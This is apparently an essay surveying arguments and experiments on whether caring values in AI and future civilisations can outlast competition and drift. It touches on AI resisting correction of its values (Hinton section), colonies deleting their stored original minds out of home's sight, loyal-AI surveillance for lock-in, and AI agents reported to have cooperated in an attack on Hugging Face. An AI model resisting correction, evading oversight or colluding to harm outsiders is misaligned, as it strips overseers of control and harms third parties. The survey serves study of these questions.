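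Suppose an expansion-only civilisation reaches a galaxy and burns all of it to travel 1 per cent faster to the next. A caring civilisation that started 10 light-years from the first would have to burn its galaxies too, or it would end up enclosed in a region about 1,000 light-years across, roughly a hundredth of the width of the Milky Way.

Even then it might not lose everything. Shulman noted that nobody who wanted resources for something other than expansion would burn the last ones, because there would be nowhere further to go. The outermost tenth of a sphere's radius contains 27 per cent of its volume, so a civilisation that burned everything on the way and stopped burning at the start of that last tenth could still use about a quarter of what it reached. A neighbour that only wanted to expand would burn its own share to the end, and might then try to take what the other had saved.

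### Advantages that caring minds can't copy

Carlsmith lists several other ways in which a rival could do something that a mind with good values couldn't or wouldn't copy.

- **Moral constraints.** A rival may be willing to lie, steal and break promises.
- **Harmful strategies.** The most effective way to grow might involve suffering, exploitation or tyranny. Free societies have done well for about 100 years, but Carlsmith doubts that so short a record covers all the ways to organise a society.
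- **Fragile dependants.** People with biological bodies need air, food and protection, so whoever cares about them has something for an enemy to attack.
- **Indifference to value drift.** A mind that doesn't care what its descendants value can skip the expense of keeping their values the same.
- **Less reflection.** A mind that never stops to ask whether it is making a mistake can act sooner, even if it would regret the result.

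He also mentions that it may be easier to persuade people of some values than others. Several of these advantages could be small. A civilisation might protect a billion people on one planet with a tiny fraction of its resources, and lying would help little among minds that could inspect one another. The advantage of acting sooner is harder to dismiss, since a delay of a few years could decide the outcome between close neighbours.

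A questioner at the talk pointed out that bad values can be a handicap too. A tyrant may have fragile favourites, and a cruel mind may insist on its own pointless rules. Carlsmith agreed that he was free to pick the worst possible rival for each example, and he took some comfort from this because those rivals may not arise. He also doubted that one could rank all competitors from weakest to strongest. A set of values might do well against some opponents and badly against others, just as a shark beats a gorilla in water but loses to it on land.

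It is also unclear who would build an expansion-only mind. Shulman thought that launching the first probes would take enormous effort, and that few people would support a project that promised them only more probes. Backers of a caring mission could hope for scientific discoveries, defence against aliens or happy descendants. But expansion-only values could arise without anyone choosing them. Carlsmith worries that minds may gradually come to want growth for its own sake, much as someone saving for retirement may keep saving after she has more than she could ever spend. Minds that changed this way might gain a slight advantage, and selection would then push them further in the same direction.

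### The dangers of prevention

If expansion-only minds would win and no one can bargain with them, the remaining option is to stop them from arising or growing strong. Carlsmith thinks the best futures would probably require a good deal of this. It could mean a ban on creating such minds, or enforced limits on reproduction, weapons, new technology and travel to other stars.

These are frightening powers to give anyone. Carlsmith compares their use to the Greek myth of Cronus, who ate his children because a prophecy said one of them would overthrow him. A government that can search every laboratory and stop every unapproved spacecraft can also crush its critics. It might merely be incompetent, or it might keep newcomers out and never improve, like an old monopoly. People who support central control usually imagine the version they would design themselves, but they may get a much worse one.

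A narrow ban would be less dangerous. Another questioner suggested allowing all values except those of expansion-only minds. Carlsmith agreed that this would help if such minds were the only serious problem. But the authorities would still need a way to tell an expansion-only mind from an ambitious one, and the gradual change he describes has no obvious point at which to intervene.

Hanson warned that restraint on Earth wouldn't stop aliens from expanding. Carlsmith guesses that life is so rare that there may be no aliens within our reach. If he is right, the rivals that matter will come from Earth, and people can act before any of them leave.

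### What physics could settle

Whether defence is easier than attack in space may matter more than anything else. If whoever arrives first can hold a star system with few resources, caring minds need only a fair share of the first arrivals. A commenter on Carlsmith's talk put the chance of this at about 80 per cent, because space is vast and an attacker would have to send far more than a defender already had in place. On that view, doing nothing about expansion-only minds would lose about 20 per cent of the future's value on average. The commenter acknowledged that the most efficient structures might be enormous and unable to dodge, making them easy targets. Carlsmith is surprised that people are so confident about the outcome of such wars when none has been fought.

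The value of burning resources depends on how fast probes can go. A probe at 99.9 per cent of the speed of light needs about 3.5 times as much energy as one at 99 per cent, but it arrives less than 1 per cent sooner. Launch energy needn't be the limit, since with a perfectly efficient launcher, about five milliseconds of the Sun's output could bring a one-tonne probe to within one part in a billion of the speed of light. Surviving collisions with dust and stopping at the destination would be harder. If these difficulties limited every probe to the same top speed, burning a galaxy would gain nothing, and a civilisation could keep up without sacrificing the places where it hoped people would live.

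A theory of competition would also have to cover what happens behind the front of expansion. Shulman's example has two sides with fixed goals, and Crawford's has groups that spread at mostly constant rates. A fuller model would let colonists attack, make agreements, redesign themselves and change their values, and would show how often the more caring side survived. Nobody yet has realistic figures for the resources needed for defence and for keeping a goal unchanged, which such a model would require.

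The most worrying possibility in physics is vacuum decay. Empty space may not be in its lowest possible energy state. If something tipped a small region into a lower one, the change could spread at nearly the speed of light and destroy everything in its path. The same commenter put the chance that a civilisation could cause this at around 40 per cent, based on what well-informed people had told him. If one could, defending individual stars would not be enough, because a single hostile group with few resources could destroy them all. Caring minds would have to watch everyone everywhere, which would require the kind of central control that Carlsmith fears.

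## Whether values last long enough to shape the far future

Shulman's probes will create happy lives in distant galaxies only if they still have that goal when they arrive. The same doubt applies to every effort to give the first superintelligences good values. The goals of the first few powerful minds could determine what most of the future contains if values can last for billions of years. But if values change freely over thousands of years, the descendants of a kind superintelligence may be no kinder than those of a cruel one.

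Whether values last affects even the case for preventing human extinction. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill argues that extinction might not leave our part of the universe empty. If humans died out but most other mammals survived, he thinks another species would probably build a civilisation in time. If none did, he estimates a chance of about 50 per cent that aliens would eventually settle the region. If both chances were one-half, the region would have a one-in-four chance of staying empty. Otherwise, extinction would change who lived there. Someone who expects no values to last has little reason to prefer humans to their replacements, or to AIs that seize power.

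### Copying, checking and restoring

Holden Karnofsky has argued that this could be the most important century in history. In Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"*, he called the idea of very long-lasting societies a weak point of his case because no detailed technical report supported it. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, gives a much fuller argument. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human. Lock-in is a sharp and lasting fall in uncertainty about how some feature of the future will turn out. Finnveden and colleagues claim that AGI would make it feasible to build institutions that pursue almost any chosen goal for millions of years, and perhaps trillions, though they don't claim that anyone will build one.

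Their argument starts with the limits of written records, which preserve only a little of what their writers thought. Nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible about technologies they never imagined. An institution could instead store an entire digital mind and question it about new cases. Error correction, which Shulman's probes also rely on, would keep the file exact, and copies in many places would protect it from fires and earthquakes.

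Even if the original mind is stored perfectly, the minds that run the institution have to learn about the world, and learning may change what they want. So before an important decision, the institution would start up a fresh copy of the original mind, tell it only what it needed to know, and ask for its judgement. MacAskill compares this to a Supreme Court that could summon the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton and ask them what the American constitution meant. The institution would also return its working minds to a tested state often, and have less experienced copies supervise the more experienced ones.

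Finally, the institution would have to survive its enemies. If loyal AIs did every essential job, no strike or mutiny could bring it down. These AIs could also outnumber everyone else and watch for anyone building weapons or leaving for another star.

### Voting among copies

Some drift is random, and majority voting can remove most of it. Suppose each working copy has a 10 per cent chance of drifting in a year, independently of the others, and that all drifted copies vote for the same wrong option. Among three copies, the wrong option wins if two or three have drifted, which has a probability of

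3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

| Number of copies | Chance of a wrong majority after one year | Chance after ten years with no restoration |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 65% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 72% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 77% |
| 11 | 0.03% | 85% |
| 21 | 0.0001% | 92% |

With 21 copies, the majority is wrong in about one in 740,000 votes. But voting works only if the copies are regularly restored. After ten years without restoration, most of them will probably have drifted, and adding voters then makes a wrong result more likely.

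Voting also fails when the copies all make the same error. If there is a 1 per cent chance each year that some persuasive argument changes every copy in the same way, adding copies cannot bring the yearly risk below 1 per cent. Over a century, the chance of at least one such event is 63 per cent. Finnveden and colleagues suggest presenting the facts to different copies in different orders, to see whether the order affects their verdicts. If an argument still caused trouble, a cautious institution could prevent its minds from hearing it.

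They are confident about storage but less confident about drift, because they can't identify and rule out every possible cause of drift. Over very long periods, even tiny risks add up. An institution with a one-in-a-million chance of failing each year has a 37 per cent chance of lasting a million years and almost no chance of lasting a billion.

### Why history may be a poor guide

Rulers have often planned for eternity and failed. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years. MacAskill replies that past instability doesn't rule out later stability, just as a roulette ball jumps about unpredictably before it settles in a slot. In the past, rulers died and couldn't choose what the next generation would value, and inventions, disasters or foreign armies upset their plans. Digital minds needn't age, and their makers could choose their values. A zealot could edit his own mind so that no evidence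 would ever shake his faith. New inventions would also become rarer once a civilisation had made most of the possible discoveries.

A government wouldn't need all these powers at once. It might secure its position for ten years, use that time to secure the next twenty, and then the next forty. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". If the periods kept doubling, 27 of them would cover more than a billion years. But the government has to succeed every time, and with a 95 per cent chance at each step, it would have about a 25 per cent chance of completing all 27. The plan works well only if later steps become safer than earlier ones.

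Abolishing death might also prolong dictators' rule less than expected. Finnveden and colleagues cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg indicating that the average dictator would stay in power only about four years longer if people didn't age. Most dictators apparently lose power for reasons other than aging, so the case for lock-in depends more on loyal AI staff than on immortal leaders.

MacAskill estimates that the variance in the future's value, a measure of how widely the possible outcomes differ, will fall by about a third this century. He expects most of that fall to come from events other than human extinction or an AI takeover. The figure is his personal judgement, and nobody has a model that could confirm it.

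### Cultures that drift

Hanson answered an earlier version of MacAskill's argument in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, an Overcoming Bias review of the book *What We Owe the Future*. He pointed out that the values of firms, cities and nations often change greatly, even though these groups can outlive all their members. Software doesn't age either, he noted, but it "rots". He also doubts that an AI will keep its values in a separate part of its mind that learning never changes.

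Firms change partly because new people replace old ones, and an institution made of restored copies could avoid this turnover. The example of software is harder to answer, because an old program may stop working even though every bit is intact, when the machines and programs around it have changed.

In *Our Big Oops* (Overcoming Bias), Hanson argues that human values are already drifting. Three centuries ago there were hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures. When one adopted harmful customs, famine, war or disease soon destroyed it, and its neighbours took its land. Today a single elite culture sets norms for most of the world, cultures rarely die, and people admire activists who change norms for reasons unrelated to survival. Norms that are hard for one person to change alone, such as family size, can therefore drift far in a harmful direction before anything corrects them.

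Hanson expects the world's population and economy to peak and then shrink, and innovation to stop. Small religious groups such as the Amish, who double in number every 20 years, would inherit the world. At that rate, their numbers would grow about 33,000-fold in 300 years. They would then become rich and peaceful, and their own values would begin to drift too.

Hanson uses "maladaptive" to mean bad at lasting, so a maladaptive culture isn't necessarily a morally bad one. His account is most convincing about birth rates, where the effect on population is easy to measure. It is more speculative about the other trends he lists, such as overspending on medicine, which have many possible causes. If he is right, a culture can lose its concern for others even when no rival gains from the loss, because nothing maintains that concern.

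Digital minds may also be subject to cultural drift. In *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds* (Overcoming Bias), Hanson sees no reason for them to drift at a very different rate from us if they inherit our mix of reluctance to change and admiration for people who bring it about. Engineers might leave out the admiration. But Hanson also warns that strict human control would stop digital minds from forming separate cultures, leaving little variety for selection to act on.

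### Old goals in a new world

Learning can change what a goal means even when its wording stays the same. Suppose an institution's founders order it to preserve democracy for ever, with one vote for each person. Centuries later, a citizen who lives as software makes a million copies of herself the day before an election. The archived order is intact, but it doesn't specify whether she now has one vote or a million. Finnveden and colleagues would put the question to the founders' stored minds. Those minds would first have to learn about a world unlike their own, and their answer might depend on who taught them.

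Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, has examined a more general worry, the "Alignment Drift Hypothesis". An AI that follows its makers' intentions is in a very specific state, like a warm pot in a cold room. Random motion spreads the pot's heat through the room, and chaotic changes to an AI's memory might similarly move the AI out of its specific state. But a stove can keep the pot warm for as long as someone supplies fuel. The analogy suggests that good values will need constant upkeep, but it doesn't imply that the upkeep must fail.

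### Successors too far away to supervise

Supervision becomes much harder across space. A question sent to Alpha Centauri, the nearest star system, takes more than four years to arrive, and the reply takes just as long. Millidge notes that a mind can't think as one being with delays that long, so a civilisation around the Sun would have to send out successors and trust them. A probe in a galaxy a billion light-years away could exchange only a few messages with home before the stars had changed.

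A mind would have less reason to launch a probe if it expected the probe to end up with different values from its own. Millidge therefore thinks how quickly values diverge will limit how large a region can share one set of values. If each colony founds the next and has a 99 per cent chance of passing on its values intact, the chance that the original values survive 100 such steps is only 37 per cent.

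Finnveden and colleagues think colonies could keep their original values without talking to one another. Each expedition could carry the original minds with it and check every new colony against them, so that small changes wouldn't accumulate from one colony to the next. If two branches met millions of years later, they could settle their differences by rules both had carried from the start. This works as long as somebody in each colony still wants to consult the original minds. Most agents would want to protect their goals, as Omohundro's chess robot does, but a colony whose minds had already changed would protect its new goals, and could delete the original minds years before anyone at home found out.

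### Whether minds would come to agree

Drift would be much less worrying if thoughtful minds eventually reached the same values wherever they began. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, examines whether they would. People with very different outlooks already agree that health, wealth and freedom are good. MacAskill and Moorhouse consider this weak evidence of deeper agreement, because these things help with almost any aim. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters and someone who thinks what matters is that people get what they want would both pay for a hospital. But with far better technology, the first might fill a galaxy with constantly blissful minds that wanted almost nothing, which the second would consider a waste.

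People also have practical reasons to agree. The Mormon church endorsed polygamy until the American government put it under intense pressure. In 1890 its president announced a revelation against the practice, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. Their disapproval may be sincere, but it is poor evidence that reflection alone would have led Mormons to reject polygamy.

Most people have done little moral reflection so far, and more of it could make their views diverge. Two walkers whose paths differ by one degree are 17 centimetres apart after 10 metres, but nearly 3 kilometres apart after 160 kilometres. People who could redesign their own minds might take moral reflection much further, so small differences between their views could become large.

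Superintelligent advisers could correct people's factual and logical mistakes, but people might not want to follow the advice. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine someone buying a birthday present for his partner. He may suspect that after countless years of reflection he would no longer favour his partner over a stranger, but still buy the present. Wealth also doesn't reliably make people generous. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the world's billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, roughly 6 per cent of what their fortunes would earn at a 5 per cent return.

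Moral realism would make agreement more likely, since there would be moral truths for minds to discover, but minds might discover them and be unmoved, like Dung's professor. If there are no such truths, MacAskill and Moorhouse see nothing that would draw different minds to the same detailed answers. Even two people who both wanted as much happiness as possible would have to agree on which experiences were best, including some that no human has ever had. They conclude that shared human nature is too weak to produce this agreement. They think it more likely that most minds would agree, or that hardly any would, than that humans would reach an agreement AIs didn't share.

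### When trade could replace agreement

A good future may not require agreement if groups can bargain. Suppose two groups each control half of all resources, and one values only bliss while the other values only wisdom. If each uses its own half, each gets 50 per cent of what it could have had. But if they pool their resources to create beings who are both blissful and wise, and each group considers these lives 90 per cent as good as lives devoted to its own value, each gets 90 per cent. Groups can also gain from bargaining when one is in a hurry and the other can wait.

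Trade helps groups much less when they want every galaxy for different and very specific purposes. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of two groups that both value worship but disagree about which god deserves it. No act of worship serves both, so neither group can do much better than keeping its own half of the galaxies. Either group might strike a better bargain with someone who cares mainly about nature.

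The caring side also needs something to trade with. If a minority cares about digital minds and everyone else is indifferent, the minority could pay the others to treat digital minds well, perhaps quite cheaply. It couldn't if one ruler owned everything, or if a majority could ban what the minority valued.

Caring about others exposes people to a particular kind of threat. Someone who doesn't mind whether animals suffer can threaten to torment them unless an animal lover hands over her property. She must then either give up her property or risk the animals being tormented. If terrible suffering takes few resources to create, even a few threats carried out could outweigh a great deal of good. MacAskill and Moorhouse think reliable protection against threats would be worth giving up a lot to get.

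These arguments made MacAskill somewhat more hopeful. He once put the expected value of the future, if civilisation survives, at less than 1 per cent of what it could be, and now puts it at 5 to 10 per cent.

### The cost of fixing values

A civilisation that locks in its care for others also locks in its mistakes about who needs care. Suppose its founders give weight to every human but none to digital minds, and store their values permanently. A century later, one of its AIs concludes that millions of digital workers are suffering. The institution that protects the founders' values restarts a stored original mind to check the AI, and the original finds that the AI has abandoned the founders' rule. This looks like drift, so the institution resets the AI. Because the check detects any departure from the founders' values, it would stop an AI from becoming kinder than the founders as well as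 from becoming cruel.

MacAskill and Moorhouse observe that much past progress happened because mistreated groups spoke up for themselves. Chickens can't do that, and designers could make digital workers who never complain. Choosing the next generation's values could also end a source of moral progress, if MacAskill is right that some moral progress happens when the young replace the old.

An institution that was very worried about value drift could forbid philosophy altogether, so that even incoherent values might last. Finnveden and colleagues add that it could also halt technological progress to avoid facing new dilemmas. But the ageing Sun will make Earth uninhabitable for complex life in one to two billion years, and a civilisation that halted progress too early might be unable to leave, in which case its values would be lost when it died out.

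A more flexible plan is to fix the rules for how values may change, for example by protecting open debate and voting without deciding their results in advance. In an interview with Robert Wiblin recorded in February 2026, MacAskill advised against aiming at any particular utopia, because we don't know enough about what the best future would be. His book describes a "lock-in paradox", in which people must lock in some institutions to stop anyone from locking in everything. Hanson objects that a central power strong enough to guard centuries of debate could also end it, and he expects values to freeze sooner under such a power than under open competition.

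Even the most open procedure has to begin with a decision about who takes part. If the founders give votes only to humans, digital minds will have to rely on human goodwill for as long as the rule lasts. Giving a vote to every copy of a digital mind would let whoever makes copies fastest outvote everyone else and decide the future.

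## Attempts to build care into AI and what tests show

Someone has to build good values into a machine before those values can last for a million years. In 2025, two of the best-known AI researchers proposed that developers should try directly to make AI care. Other researchers were already measuring how language models behave when they could gain by letting others down. Most proposals for building care into AI aim to keep humans alive. They would fail if an AI killed everyone and then spent a billion years doing physics, even though intelligence would have survived and progressed.

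### Maternal instincts

At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, Geoffrey Hinton proposed giving AI something like a maternal instinct (Rogelberg, 2025, *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*). Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose work on neural networks underlies today's AI, puts the chance that AI will wipe out humanity at 10 to 20 per cent. Like Omohundro, he expects very capable machines to want to survive and to gain more control. He thinks that trying to keep them permanently subservient won't work (The Decoder, *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts*). He told the conference that he knows only one example of a more intelligent being controlled by a less intelligent one, a mother controlled by her baby (Fortune, 2025).

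Hinton thinks most superintelligent AIs would keep the maternal instinct even if they could remove it, "because they don't want us to die", as quoted by the technology columnist Palmer. A motherly AI might resist losing its care for us as stubbornly as the paperclip maker would resist losing its interest in paperclips. But it would protect a flawed instinct just as stubbornly. If engineers accidentally built an AI that put our safety above all else and never let us take a risk, it wouldn't want them to correct it.

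A baby can sway its mother only because evolution has already made her care, so engineers can't learn from the example how to produce that care. Maternal care is also partial. A bear that would die for her cubs is dangerous to anyone else who comes near them, and a machine's closest equivalent to offspring may be its own copies. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist who spoke at the same conference, disagreed with Hinton because she wants AI that preserves human dignity and agency. Children eventually grow up and make their own decisions, but in Hinton's analogy humans would never catch up with the AI that mothers them.

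### Care for all sentient life

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, said in a November 2025 interview with Patel that the first superintelligences should care about sentient life, meaning every being that can feel. He thinks this may be easier to achieve than care for humans alone, because the AI will itself be sentient. People seem to model others with the same brain circuits they use to model themselves, since this is the most efficient way to do it. Sutskever suggests that empathy, including people's limited empathy for animals, is a by-product of this. An AI that used its model of itself to understand others might come to care about them in the same way.

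Yoshida and Man's food-sharing simulation is evidence against the last step of Sutskever's argument, because agents that understood a partner's hunger didn't share food until the experimenters built in concern for the partner. The argument also requires the AI to be sentient, which nobody knows how to check.

Patel objected that most sentient beings will be AIs. With 10 billion humans and a trillion sentient AIs, humans would make up about 1 per cent of the total, and with a quadrillion AIs, 0.001 per cent. An AI that gave every sentient being equal weight might reasonably devote almost all its resources to other AIs. Sutskever accepted that care for sentient life may not be the best criterion, but he wanted companies to have it on a short list of ideas. He also wanted some limit on the power of the strongest systems, though he didn't know how to impose one. He said that even a sensible goal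 could have results we dislike if a powerful enough system pursued it single-mindedly.

Sutskever expects things to go well for quite some time if the first several superintelligences care about people, but he is less sure about what happens later. Everyone might have a personal AI that earns money for them, argues for their interests in politics and sends them a short report. They would read and approve the report but no longer take part in anything, which he considers precarious. His solution, which he says he doesn't like, is for people to become part AI through advanced brain implants, so that they understand whatever the AI understands. Their safety would then come from being involved in decisions and depend less on the AI's kindness.

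Sutskever also described how little anyone knows about building care. It is easy to imagine how genes could make us like the smell of food, because the nose has sensors for the chemicals involved. It is much harder to imagine how they could make us care about our social standing, which no sensor detects and the brain has to work out from many clues. He once wondered whether evolution had marked the place in the brain where such conclusions usually form, but he rejected the idea because some people lose half their brain in childhood and still develop all the usual regions in the remaining half. Engineers who want to copy a maternal instinct would therefore have to copy a mechanism that nobody has identified.

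They may not need to copy it. Language models have already learned a lot about care from human writing, even if Heylighen is right that they have no drives of their own. Researchers can test how much what they have learned affects what they do.

### Asking a model to care

In 2025 Ruben Laukkonen and colleagues tried the simplest method, asking a model to care. They took four principles from contemplative traditions, mainly Buddhism: watching one's own thoughts, holding beliefs and goals lightly, not separating oneself sharply from others, and boundless care, which is the bodhisattva's commitment. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4o 100 requests designed to tempt a model into harmful answers. It answered each request once without added instructions and six more times with different ones. The instruction on boundless care told the model to treat every being's suffering as a sign that the model itself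 was going wrong. GPT-4o also scored every answer out of 100.

The answers to the bare requests averaged 59.4. With the instruction on boundless care the average rose to 71.6, and with all four principles together it rose to 74.7. Researchers often express such a difference as Cohen's d, the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of scores around them. Here the spread was about 16 points, so

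d = (74.7 − 59.4)/16 ≈ 0.96

By convention, anything above 0.8 is a large effect.

Compassion may not have caused most of the improvement. One of the other instructions asked the model to examine its assumptions, the limits of its knowledge and the harm it might do, but didn't mention compassion. That instruction raised the average to 68.9, which was more than 60 per cent of the full improvement. The marking scheme also favoured the contemplative answers, because 40 per cent of the mark was for wisdom, empathy and constructive guidance. In one example, a user who hasn't studied for a test asks for help cheating. The model without instructions declines in one sentence. The model with the instruction on boundless care sympathises, suggests talking to the teacher and offers to help with revision. The second answer isn't obviously safer than the first, though most people would prefer it.

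Laukkonen and colleagues also had models play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly and reported an effect size (d) above 7. The height difference between men and women has a d of a little under 2. A d of 7 would normally mean that the two groups' scores had almost no overlap.

Numbers this large are possible because a language model with the same prompt tends to do nearly the same thing every time, so the spread is tiny. Shimo, in *Prompt-Based Alignment Has a Ceiling*, describes a hobbyist's attempt to repeat the experiment, and the same programmer, as shimo4228, in *Contemplative Agent Rules*, gives figures for a version closer to the original. In that version, a small model played ten rounds against an opponent that always defected. It cooperated in 5 per cent of rounds without the contemplative prompt and 95 per cent with it. There were only two runs of each kind. If the model cooperated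 0 and 1 times without the prompt and 9 and 10 times with it, the spread within each pair is 7.07 percentage points, and

d = 90/7.07 ≈ 12.7

This matches the published figure. The contemplative prompt nearly states the desired answer, since it includes an instruction to avoid adversarial behaviour driven by self-centred priorities. If an experimenter told people to clap whenever a light came on, the effect size (d) would also be huge, and it would measure how reliably they follow instructions.

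Prompts can also make a model selfish, so care that comes from a prompt depends on whoever writes it. Phelps and colleagues (2025) gave the older model GPT-3.5 roles such as "selfless philanthropist" and "ruthless equities trader" before it played similar games, and its level of cooperation matched the role.

Shimo's first experiment set three models against six fixed opponents for 20 rounds each. The table shows how often the models cooperated.

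| Model | All opponents, without the prompt | All opponents, with it | Constant defector, without the prompt | Constant defector, with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen 2.5 (7 billion parameters)** | 52.5% | 99.2% | 5% | 95% |
| **Qwen 3.5 (9 billion parameters)** | 61.7% | 70.0% | 10% | 20% |
| **GPT-4o mini** | 75.0% | 87.5% | 10% | 25% |

With the prompt, Qwen 2.5 cooperated in 19 of 20 rounds with the constant defector and lost 96 points to 1. Its total score against all six opponents fell from 285 to 271. If points decided which agents got copied, the caring version would soon disappear wherever defectors were common.

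Shimo concludes that smarter models resist such prompts, but the experiment had only one trial per model, and another of his results suggests a different explanation. With Laukkonen and colleagues' wording, Qwen 3.5's cooperation rate rose from 62.5 to 91.7 per cent, and its total score rose slightly, from 275 to 281. It did especially well against an opponent that defects in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. With the prompt, Qwen forgave the first defection, and the two then cooperated in 95 per cent of rounds, compared with none without it. The wording of the prompt may therefore matter more than the model's ability, and a forgiving agent can score higher if its opponent responds to forgiveness.

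### Training a model to care

A prompt works only while someone supplies it, so other researchers have tried to change the model itself. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) trained a model on about 3,000 artificial documents that showed compassion for animals and resembled the ordinary text from which a model first learns language. It scored 77 per cent on a test of reasoning about animal welfare. A model trained instead on sample questions and answers, which developers use later to teach models to follow instructions, scored 40 per cent. The first model did no worse on tests of safety and ability. It also showed more concern for humans, which gives some support to Sutskever's hope that an AI could learn a broad concern for other beings.

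The effect was fragile. It survived further training better than the effect of sample instructions did, but its advantage was gone after 5,000 examples of unrelated instructions, which neither argued against compassion nor rewarded cruelty. Redwood Research's comparison of good values to a pot that needs a stove to stay warm seems apt here. The test also scored what the model wrote about animals, and writing kindly about an animal takes less concern than giving something up for it.

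### Groups that share and groups that exhaust

Games between several agents bear more directly on whether a society of AIs could last. In 2024 Giorgio Piatti and colleagues built GovSim, a simulation in which five language-model agents share a resource, such as a lake that starts at its limit of 100 tonnes of fish. Each month the agents decide how much to catch and then discuss it, and the remaining stock doubles, up to the limit. If each agent takes 10 tonnes a month, the lake recovers completely every time. If each takes 12, the stock falls to 80 tonnes by the start of the second month and 40 by the start of the third, which is too little for another catch of 60.

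Most of the models emptied the lake, and even the best one kept its resource going in fewer than 54 per cent of runs. Many agents failed because they didn't work out how their catch would affect the group in the long term. They did better when the experimenters prompted them to ask what would happen if everyone did the same, and worse when they couldn't talk to one another. An agent could therefore ruin the lake without being selfish, by failing to foresee the result. The tests used models from 2024, and today's are much better at planning.

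Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes studied cooperation across generations in the same year. Their agents took turns giving each other resources, and the recipient gained twice what the donor gave up. Donors could see how the recipient had treated others. After each generation the richest half survived, and newcomers read the survivors' strategies before writing their own. Over ten generations, societies of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet did much better than those of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, which in turn did better than those of GPT-4o. Claude's societies did better still when agents could spend resources to punish others, but the other models couldn't make good use of this. Results also varied between runs of the same model, so small early differences could change how a society developed.

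This is one of the few experiments in which selection acts on language-model agents, and it produced generosity in one case and little in others. That fits Millidge's view that competition can lead to cooperation but need not. However, selection acted only on short written strategies. The model that read them stayed the same, including any concern for others its makers had trained into it.

### Reasoning and generosity

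Since 2024, developers have trained many models to reason at length before they answer. Yuxuan Li and Hirokazu Shirado tested whether such reasoning makes models more cooperative (reported in Shirado 2025). They used a public goods game with groups of four. Each player has 100 points and can keep them or put them into a pool, which the experimenters double and divide equally. If everyone contributes, each player ends up with 200 points. But a player who contributes 100 points gets only 50 back from that contribution, so each player always does better by keeping the points.

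GPT-4o contributed 96 per cent of the time, and OpenAI's reasoning model o1 only 20 per cent. The two models differ in other ways too, so Li and Shirado also had GPT-4o reason step by step, and its cooperation fell by about half. They found the same tendency in models from Google and the Chinese company DeepSeek. Reasoning models were also less willing to punish cheats at their own expense. In games with several rounds, groups with more reasoning models earned less in total.

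In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), David Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues let agents choose between a group with rewards and punishments and one without. Some ordinary models sustained high cooperation, while reasoning models such as o1 often took the benefits and contributed little.

These results are some evidence against the view that care grows with intelligence, and they fit Millidge's suggestion that moral rules are shortcuts for minds that can't work out every consequence. But o1 may have treated the game as a puzzle with a correct answer, because its training rewarded it for solving puzzles, and in a single round the textbook answer is to keep the points. Also, perfect reasoners who expected to meet again would have good reason to cooperate. The models in these experiments could see the advantage of cheating once, but they didn't always reason well enough to avoid the harm it did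 to the group.

### How more recent models cooperate

*Playing Against the Machine* (2026) reviews experiments in which language models cooperate at high rates in repeated games, mostly by always cooperating or by playing tit-for-tat. Their behaviour hardly changes with the chance of another round or the reward for cooperating. People, by contrast, respond strongly to the chance of another round, and a purely self-interested player would cheat if another round was unlikely.

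The models may just be repeating a habit learned from human texts. Such a habit could protect partners too weak to retaliate, since it doesn't depend on fear of punishment. But it isn't clearly concern for others. An agent that cared about its partner should cooperate more as the partner stands to gain more, unless it cared so much that it would cooperate at any reward. The habit can also break easily, as when GPT-4 tended to stop cooperating for good after a single defection.

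Models from different companies also behave differently. The Decoder's *Researchers reveal that AI models have distinct strategic fingerprints* describes seven tournaments in which researchers at King's College London and Oxford had models make more than 30,000 decisions. In every round, the researchers told each model the rewards, the history of the game and the chance that the game would end. Google's models readily exploited partners who were too trusting. OpenAI's kept cooperating even when it hurt them, and Anthropic's were the quickest to forgive. All the models could understand the game, so their makers' training choices probably explain much of the difference.

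An agent may also cooperate because it expects its partner to think as it does. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), which Vincent Conitzer co-wrote, finds that telling language models how similar they are to the other player can induce them to cooperate. One line of reasoning behind this uses the traders' rewards. Let s be the chance that both traders make the same choice. A trader who sends a full crate can then expect 3s, and one who sends an empty crate can expect

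s + 5(1 − s) = 5 − 4s

Sending a full crate is at least as good when s is 5/7 (about 71 per cent) or higher. Philosophers dispute whether this reasoning is sound, because the first trader's choice doesn't cause the second trader's.

If AIs do reason this way, they may find it easy to trust one another. Sutskever told Patel that language models from different companies are so alike because they learn from the same data. Humans make decisions by a very different process, so a superintelligence would have much less reason of this kind to cooperate with us. It could also trust a near-copy of itself without caring about it.

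Developers can try to support cooperation with mechanisms outside the AIs themselves. *CoopEval* (2026) tests such mechanisms together with the agents that use them. Contracts and courts play a similar role in human societies by allowing people to trade with strangers they have no reason to love. Such mechanisms could keep a society of AIs stable even if its members cared little for one another, but someone would have to make sure that they also protected weaker beings outside that society.

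### Cooperation against outsiders

Rivalry with outsiders can strengthen cooperation within a group. *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents* (Tonini and Galke, 2025) tested a theory that humans became cooperative through a combination of repeated dealings and competition between groups. Teams of agents played the prisoner's dilemma in a simulated tournament. The combination made the agents more cooperative, even when they met a partner for the first time.

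Cooperation of this kind has also appeared outside games. METR's August 2026 report on an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, describes AI agents that cooperated on a large scale while harming outsiders. Those agents would have scored highly on a test that measured only how well they shared information and divided the work. A test of concern for others therefore has to include someone whom the group could gain from harming and who can't retaliate.

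### What short tests can measure

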